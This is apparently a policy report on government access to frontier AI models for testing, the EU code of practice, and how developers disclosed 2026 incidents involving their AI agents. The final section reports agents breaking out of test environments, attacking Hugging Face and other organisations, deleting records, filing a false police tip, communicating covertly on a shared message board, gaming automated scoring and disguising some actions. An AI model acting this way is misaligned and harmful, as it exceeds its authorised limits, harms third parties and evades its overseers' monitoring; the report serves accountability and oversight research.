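AISI's access also depends on the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from the newest models. On 12 October 2026 Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The change followed work with the developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). During the block, a developer may have been unable to keep its promise to the British even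 if it wanted to. Scores of how much access companies give AISI should therefore exclude such periods.

### CAISI's agreements

The American institute has made its access more formal through agreements with developers. It signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under the Biden administration, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

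NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes new agreements that, like the first two, cover testing before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. Experts from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models.

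A signed agreement is an improvement on Bletchley because each side at least knows what it has accepted, but the public knows less. NIST's announcement includes no minimum testing period and nothing about publishing results, so a developer could give CAISI a model two days before launch and still appear to outsiders to be in full compliance. CAISI also serves as the industry's main point of contact in the government while evaluating its models.

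The renegotiation shows that the government can also change its side of a voluntary arrangement. The Trump administration asked for an emphasis on national security, and NIST's announcement accordingly presents the work as a matter of security and international competition. Companies will find security testing easier to accept than tests for harms such as discrimination or effects on children, and an agreement on security testing gives the government no access for those other tests.

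### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta is missing from CAISI's announced agreements, even though Clegg had named the American institute as the company's principal relationship. Its position in Britain is also unclear. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI had pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. A few weeks later he claimed access to "almost" every frontier model from Western companies, without naming the exceptions. Meta may have private arrangements with either institute, but developers that cooperate have mostly been willing to make it public, so its absence from both lists is probably some evidence that it has none.

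No Chinese developer appears on either list, and none took part in the Bletchley session on testing, although China signed the summit's general declaration. Narayan's phrase "Western companies" also excludes them. In a sense this matters less for testers, because many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and AISI or CAISI can test them without asking the developer.

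Without early access, government testers can examine an open-weight model only after its release, when the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A developer that finds a serious flaw in a model it hosts can still restrict or withdraw it. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, but the developers of many of the strongest ones have made no public promise to allow it.

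### Money and powers

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Government funding | £360 million (about $480 million) | About $10 million for 2026 |
| Developers publicly named as giving pre-release access | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Tests completed | Over 30 models by October 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
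| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The two funding figures, both from The New York Times, are not quite comparable, because the American one covers a single year and the British one seems to cover several. But even if AISI's money were spread over a decade, it would come to about $48 million a year, nearly five times CAISI's budget. AISI employs roughly 100 people.

The better-funded institute has less leverage. Nearly all the developers whose models it wants to test are American companies, and the US government has shown that it can cut off their cooperation. CAISI has little money, but it belongs to the government that regulates these companies, buys from them and decides what they may export, so a company would hesitate to refuse it access even without a law requiring it.

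### Whether to compel access

Peter Kyle, who became Britain's technology secretary after the 2024 election, said during the campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. His government did not bring forward a bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti put it to Narayan that Britain had no prior approval regime for AI like the one it has for medicines. He replied that AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and that the right starting point was voluntary testing before release combined with enforcement of existing law afterwards (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

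In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. According to Westminster Brief, the minister answered that many of these images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law. This was a fair answer about punishment but did not address prevention, which Dodds had asked about. Her example is imperfect, however, because AISI concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the same tests, if compulsory, might also have missed the problem.

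According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute said on 13 July that AISI had strong technical ability but relied on companies' cooperation and had no link to regulatory action. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when someone identifies a harm.

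Narayan defended the voluntary system three weeks later in an interview with Paul Sandle of Reuters. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and AISI had seen agents take unauthorised actions on the live internet in its own July tests. Narayan argued that Britain was the only country besides the United States with such broad access before release, and that he cared more about protecting the public than about the mechanism. He said that if regulation came to look like a better way to do that, "of course, we will look at it". His refusal to rule out a law probably gives companies some reason to grant access, because turning AISI away now would strengthen the case for a law that they would like even less.

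The strongest argument for keeping access voluntary is that testers may get better access that way. Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI tools and information that a legislator might not have thought to ask for, and a company under legal compulsion may hand over only what the statute lists. But this argument applies only to developers that cooperate, while a statute is meant for those that don't or that later stop. If British law had required testing before release in March 2025, Google could not have sent Gemini 2.5 Pro to AISI after releasing it and said it had fulfilled its commitments.

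The government moved some way towards compulsion in the autumn. In his speech of 12 October, Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to cover serious AI incidents and near-misses. Within about a week the government had tabled a clause that went further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and impose sanctions if they refuse. The clause could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used the developer's model.

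Smith opposes the clause, partly because Parliament had so little time to examine it and partly because Britain depends on foreign models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The risk she describes is real, since a developer can respond to a demanding regulator by launching elsewhere first. But the figures are weak evidence about the effects of compulsory testing. Testing was voluntary in Britain when the delays happened, so compulsory testing can't have caused them, and the EU's rate is only four points higher despite its far more extensive AI law.

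A statute would also have limits that neither side has discussed much. If the US government again forbade American developers to share their newest models, a British order to share them would force the companies to break one country's rules or the other's, and most would presumably obey their own government. Parliament would also have to define what must be tested. As eWEEK notes, testing a model alone is different from testing an agent that can use tools, passwords and a network connection, and this summer's incidents all involved agents.

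On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The committee called AISI's work invaluable and wanted to protect the cooperation that had made it possible. But it warned that cooperation guaranteed neither access before release nor action when the government and the company assessed a model differently. Legal access alone would not stop a developer from releasing a model that AISI judged dangerous, so the committee listed the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap.

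## The European code of practice, signed in whole, in part or not at all

The European Union already has most of the powers that the British committee found missing. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU. Because the Act states developers' duties only in broad terms, the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code of practice explaining how companies can fulfil them. Companies that decline the code must still comply with the Act.

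### A voluntary code for legal duties

The code has three chapters, all published on 10 July 2025. The transparency and copyright chapters cover duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter is for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk" under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show compliance with the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by another route. Companies that do not sign have to demonstrate compliance by other means, while signatories enjoy "increased trust" from the Commission, according to its *General FAQ*.

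That trust may be worth money. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation is overstated, since a company that follows the Act in its own way owes no fine. But smaller fines for signatories do make refusing to sign more expensive.

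The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). During that year the code was close to purely voluntary, although its signatories knew that enforcement was coming.

### What companies must report, and how fast

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets fixed deadlines for signatories' reports, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

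| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a company's reasonable suspicion that its model was responsible is enough to start the two-day deadline for reporting an infrastructure incident. After the first report, signatories send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the reports must contain, including the harm, the chain of events,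 the model's part in it and the root cause. Signatories must also check the press, research papers and incident databases for possible incidents, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them, which makes it harder for a company to avoid reporting an incident by not looking for it.

These rules are far more specific than anything in the White House or Seoul commitments. They also offer modest legal protection, because the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This is not a full safe harbour, since the company could still face a fine for what the report reveals.

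A bigger weakness is the definition of a serious incident, which comes from the Act. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. All four are harms that have already happened, so the definition leaves out near-misses. It also doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so the Act may not require anyone to report the events covered by the code's five-day deadline.

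According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding. A more detailed draft on incident reporting (European Commission, September 2025) covers a separate duty for "high-risk" AI systems, not the one for general-purpose models.

This uncertainty can change a company's decision. If the company thinks the probability that the law covers the incident is q, the expected penalty in the earlier inequality falls from pF to pqF. In the example with better detection, the company disclosed because 1 + 6 was more than its cost of 5. If q is one half, the left side falls to 1 + 3 = 4 and the company stays silent. It would report only if it thought the probability of coverage was more than two-thirds.

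### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Signatories of the safety and security chapter must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their systemic-risk models, in addition to testing the models themselves. A company is exempt if it shows that the new model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. It is also exempt if it searched early enough, for example through a public call, and failed to find anyone qualified. In that case it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

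Both exceptions are sensible in principle. Not every minor update needs a new outside review, and few organisations can test for risks such as help with biological weapons. But the company makes both judgements first and has an interest in the outcome. The exception for a failed search for qualified evaluators is especially hard to check while nobody has settled who counts as qualified. In a call for a workshop on this subject, the European Commission said the AI Office was still developing requirements for evaluators' qualifications and independence.

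A regulator can at least review these judgements. According to ALLAI, signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before they put it on the market. If this rule had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Google would have had to send the AI Office a report before release, although the public might still have waited weeks for one.

The code goes beyond the Act here too. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but does not specify whether employees or outsiders must do the testing. A company that refuses to sign the code could therefore argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

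### Who signed, and the reasons for refusing

The Commission's list, in a copy from September 2026, has 21 full signatories, plus xAI.

| Position | Companies | How they must show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 13 others | By following the code |
| Signed safety and security only | xAI | By following the code on safety; by other means on transparency and copyright |
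| Refused | Meta | By other means |
| Absent from the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and other large Chinese developers | By other means, for models they offer in the EU |

The number of signatures overstates the safety chapter's reach, because many of the 13 others are small companies that probably have no systemic-risk model and so have to do almost nothing under it. The list has also become shorter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 names at the start, and at least one small firm, Accexible, was on a copy of the list that the European Commission published in April 2026 but was gone by September. The Commission's list doesn't explain why. None of the big developers that Euronews named among the first signatories has left.

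Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, before the Commission had published any signatures. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The second complaint is partly right, as the rules on outside evaluators show. But it is a less convincing reason to refuse the whole code, because Meta could have signed the other two chapters, or only those it thought matched the law.

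xAI did choose among the chapters. In a post on X at the end of that month, it said that it supported AI safety and would sign the chapter on it, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. It therefore accepted the chapter on incidents and evaluation, and its selectivity has little to do with either.

Google signed the code despite similar worries. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in a company blog post that the Act and the code might slow AI development in Europe, singling out copyright and the exposure of trade secrets. So a company's objections to the text don't reliably predict whether it will sign.

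The Chinese developers' absence is harder to interpret, because a missing signature isn't necessarily a refusal. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that have not signed but gives no reason.

The Commission says companies that have not signed the whole code must prove compliance another way. In practice, they may still be held to the code. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters by another route. If so, Meta has avoided the code's fixed deadlines for incident reports but still has to persuade officials who judge compliance against the code.

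### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

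On paper, the European Commission can demand more access than AISI gets from any developer. Under an EU regulation published on EUR-Lex, it may ask for a model's source code and weights, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's testers do. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date the regulation came into force.

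Before August, the Commission had to negotiate for access to models, like everyone else. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported that in late July the Commission was still discussing with Anthropic how to test Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had let the EU's cybersecurity agency examine the model. Anthropic had signed every chapter of the code a year earlier, but signing alone had not settled the terms of testing.

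The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported before August that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, less than half the size of AISI. Outsiders may help make up for the shortage. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, Mätzler reports, and companies that build products on someone else's model can lodge formal complaints about that model's provider.

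### The first requests for information

The AI Office's first formal step was to send companies questions. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on them on 26 August.

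According to Mondaq, one set concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

The requests were not optional, although Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for ignoring such a request or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. By contrast, Google could safely ignore the reporters and parliamentarians who asked it about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

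On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that AI providers needed to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

### The incident reports known to exist

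The Commission has confirmed that it received incident reports from OpenAI, but it has not published them. The clearest case is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Regnier confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission. The Commission could not fine anyone until ten days later, so fear of an immediate penalty can't explain the report. But OpenAI knew the powers were coming, and the incident was already public by then.

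In a second case, sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported an incident. Between May and July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for programmers as their own message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that Regnier, asked about this in September, confirmed receiving an incident report from the company. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, states that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. In his quoted remarks, Regnier doesn't say which incident the report concerned, and he declined to say when the report arrived.

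The third case is the best evidence of a gap. In September, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claims about exploiting flaws. If OpenAI's account is right, it probably had no duty to report. Euractiv suggests instead that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. Both could be true, and in either case OpenAI decided first whether to report, and the AI Office had no report to check that decision against.

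Lawyers disagree about whether even the Hugging Face attack had to be reported under the Act. Fischer and Presta argue that the Act's definition may not cover it, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. They link to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), but that article argues that the incident was reportable and that future ones may not be. Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports a further dispute over whether the rules cover tests of a model that is not yet on the market. One of the two models involved had not been released, so the answer could decide whether the Act covers much of what goes wrong in a developer's own tests.

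According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. Stegmüller says more cautiously that the Office demanded detailed information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it had neither found a breach nor imposed a sanction by mid-October. Fischer and Presta also mention no fine as of the end of November.

### Whether signing has made a difference

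Signatories and non-signatories have both had to answer questions. In an October interview, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, said the requests had gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not identify (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Whether Meta or xAI received one is not public. OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, have faced the most visible scrutiny, but their earlier admissions that their models had attacked other companies explain this better than their signatures do.

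The requests about training data come closest to a difference in treatment between signatories and non-signatories. The AI Office sent them to companies that had skipped its informal talks, whether or not those companies had signed. Signatories were probably less likely to have skipped the talks, because they already deal with the AI Office through a taskforce that it chairs. Nobody can tell whether signatories will get smaller fines until the Commission imposes one.

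Every company here was subject to the Act, so their responses can't show what OpenAI or Meta would have done about the code without a law behind it. Companies facing the same duties and the same maximum fines signed everything, one chapter or nothing, so the threat of enforcement was evidently not enough to make them all sign. A full signature doesn't guarantee generous reporting either, since OpenAI had signed every chapter and still filed no report on RubyGems. We don't know whether Meta would have reported more or less in OpenAI's place, because no comparable decision by Meta about reporting to the AI Office is public.

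## How developers disclosed the agent incidents of 2026

The dispute over RubyGems was one of several in 2026 about AI agents that reached real computer systems while their developers were training or testing them. Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google became public between July and October. Of the commitments these companies had made by that summer, only the EU code set a deadline for reporting such incidents, so the timing of the disclosures mostly reflects each company's own choices.

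| Incident | When it happened | Developer detected it | Victim or government told | Made public | First to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | – | – |
| Anthropic: break-ins at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
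| Anthropic: a fourth break-in | January | August | – | About 9 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: 20 US visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic, without naming the department |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | The police |
| Meta: a company hacked in a safety test | – | – | – | 5 August | – |
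| Google: an incident in a test | May | – | – | September | The press |

Accounts conflict on when the visa applications were filed. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (PJ Media, 2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025 and the last to May 2026. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) dates them all to 2026. The official's dates are probably more accurate, since the department received the forms.

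The delays below are ranges where only the month is known. Those for Hugging Face run from the last day of the attack.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 days | Same day | 3 days (victim), 8 days (OpenAI) |
| Medicare portal | 44–74 days | 10–40 days | – |
| Three organisations (earliest case) | 85–114 days | 3 days | 91–120 days |
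| Fourth break-in | 182–242 days | – | About 7–8 months |
| Visa applications (first 19) | About 13 months | About 1–2 weeks | 13–14 months |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 83 days |
| Google's test | – | – | 3–5 months |

The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face and Anthropic's to the three organisations would have met that deadline. OpenAI's notice to Australia and Anthropic's to Philadelphia would have missed it, although neither event would necessarily count as a breach under the code.

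### Most of the delay came before detection

Where both times are known, the company took longer to notice the incident than to tell someone about it. If Anthropic had called the Philadelphia police on the day it found the false tip, they would have heard about it after 72 days instead of 81. A promise to disclose promptly therefore achieves fairly little unless the developer also looks for incidents.

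In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic explains that OpenAI's 21 July announcement of a break-in led it to search the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The search began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test of its hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor whose test environment they were using.

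OpenAI's disclosure was thus valuable to three organisations unconnected to the company. The earlier inequality leaves out this benefit to others, and OpenAI had no way to profit from it.

Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, drew a more critical conclusion from the same dates, writing to Dario Amodei on 2 September that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026). Anthropic had already conceded that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped it find the problem sooner.

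At OpenAI, by contrast, staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were leaving each other messages in an internal software store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about related activity. The staff on call traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

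On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the software store. OpenAI shut down that copy of the store, told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw on 6 July, and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

JFrog heard within a day or so, probably because the software industry has an established routine for reporting security flaws. OpenAI seems to have had no equally clear routine for agents that break their limits. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July or understand what it meant. The company now plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who decides about telling the people affected.

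OpenAI says some early signs could, in hindsight, have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the same events more bluntly, as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on a website that collects tips about unsolved murders, claiming to remember someone near a murder scene who matched a description. A spam filter stopped the tip before any detective saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the Philadelphia police department as calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

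Anthropic said in its defence that such cases had minimal real-world impact and that the model had apparently only been producing example content. This addresses the harm done, but not why the company took nine days to tell the police after finding the tip, three times as long as it took to contact the hacked organisations in July. The low severity may explain the delay, which would be understandable, but the police could have judged the severity better than Anthropic because they knew whether anyone had acted on the tip.

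### Whether the company or an outsider spoke first

The public first learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the company itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a weekend intrusion by autonomous AI agents. When it published the disclosure, Hugging Face did not know whose model had powered the agents. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

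OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence on 20 July. OpenAI had found login credentials among its agents' files, and two of them matched credentials that Hugging Face had replaced after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its agents were probably responsible, and announced this publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

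That was fast, but by then OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, because Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. In the earlier inequality, p (the chance that silence is found out) was close to 1.

Anthropic faced much less pressure to disclose in July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed the break-ins, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published. It could probably have kept quiet for a long time, so its disclosure of 30 July is the best example in the table of a developer volunteering bad news. Still, the timing made the disclosure less damaging. OpenAI had admitted to something worse nine days earlier, and Anthropic's post lists how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, mostly in ways favourable to Anthropic.

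According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the Philadelphia police put out a press release on the morning of 9 October, and Anthropic published its report later that day. Anthropic had already told the police that it planned a report, so the press release probably didn't prompt the company to publish.

OpenAI took longer to notify the Australian government than it had taken to notify Hugging Face, which it told on the day it made the connection. An incident on 18 June involved the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, at least ten days later and possibly almost six weeks. The dates fit two possible explanations for the difference. OpenAI may have treated the Hugging Face incident as more urgent because stolen credentials might still have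 been in use there, while the Medicare incident was already more than six weeks old when OpenAI learned of it. Or it may have told Hugging Face sooner because Hugging Face had already gone public.

Google confirmed its May incident only in September, after a press report. Outsiders, including the researchers who wrote about RubyGems, also found some of OpenAI's other cases. The laboratory Transluce recorded agents that apparently belonged to OpenAI trying and failing to carry out a simple attack on the US Education Department's website, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

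Anthropic found all four of its cases in the table through its own searches. This doesn't prove that Anthropic is more candid than OpenAI, because hundreds of agents attacking a technology company over several days are much easier for an outsider to notice than a single false tip in a spam folder.

### How much the companies told

OpenAI published far more about the Hugging Face incident than its voluntary commitments required. Its technical report is 37 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The report ends with a timeline that gives the time of most events to the minute. It also includes facts that embarrass the company, such as the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue.

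OpenAI also disclosed in the report that on 26 May its agents had used exposed login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users to write to the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. The agents also used a customer's account at another affected firm to store files. The report identifies that firm only as "Organization 1".

Anthropic published its first account of the break-ins six days after finding them, and this speed made the account less accurate. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test setup and not in the models' conduct. It based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the real internet as part of a simulation. Anthropic (2026) withdrew the claim in an assessment published about six weeks later. It now thinks the models'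 reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their task. The company says it should not have made such strong claims, and attributes them to its wish to disclose quickly.

Later information also made other parts of the July account look worse. Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. When researchers restarted that model from various points in the record, it continued the attack most of the time, so the original stop may have been luck. For the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, the July post mentioned access to a database with several hundred rows. The later summary adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

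These revisions suggest that readers should treat the first account of any incident as provisional, especially where a company interprets its own model's behaviour. They don't show that Anthropic acted in bad faith in July. Anthropic's public correction counts in its favour, although METR was about to examine the same transcripts and might well have found the errors anyway.

Members of Congress had less success getting details. On 10 August Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised environment, whether the company had told anyone, and whether the three break-ins were the only ones. By his account, the company's reply of 24 August did not answer the first two questions or fully answer the third.

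About two weeks after that reply, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. The first search had missed a set of records, and staff discovered the gap while preparing transcripts for METR. Anthropic says only that the discovery was in August, so it is unclear whether the company knew about the fourth case when it replied to Casar.

The October report did not name any of the affected organisations. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic withheld the names because some of the organisations had asked it to, which is a good reason. But leaving out names also makes a company's description harder to check. The public knows that the police found the delay unacceptable because the police chose to identify themselves. An agency that wanted to stay anonymous could not have made the same complaint in public.

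### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, to investigate its agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

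Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from each other, had communicated through the message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's own report describes the agents as looking for material and solutions related to their test questions. The outside investigators concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the automated scoring worked, and less at stealing answers. They also found that agents had joined in even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

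The evidence had some gaps. There were too many transcripts for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions, although all the examples they saw were small.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the incidents during training in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's response to the whole affair. The investigators therefore had no mandate to ask why OpenAI's staff had let the evaluation continue in June. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but it was working for OpenAI as an expert assisting the company's lawyers.

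OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic kept a much narrower redaction right in October.

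OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice and gave them more access after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data and, later, about missing transcripts. They call the investigation an excellent precedent.

The investigators are also unusually frank about their own incentives. METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who need a company's permission to return have some reason to be gentle, even if the company never pressures them.

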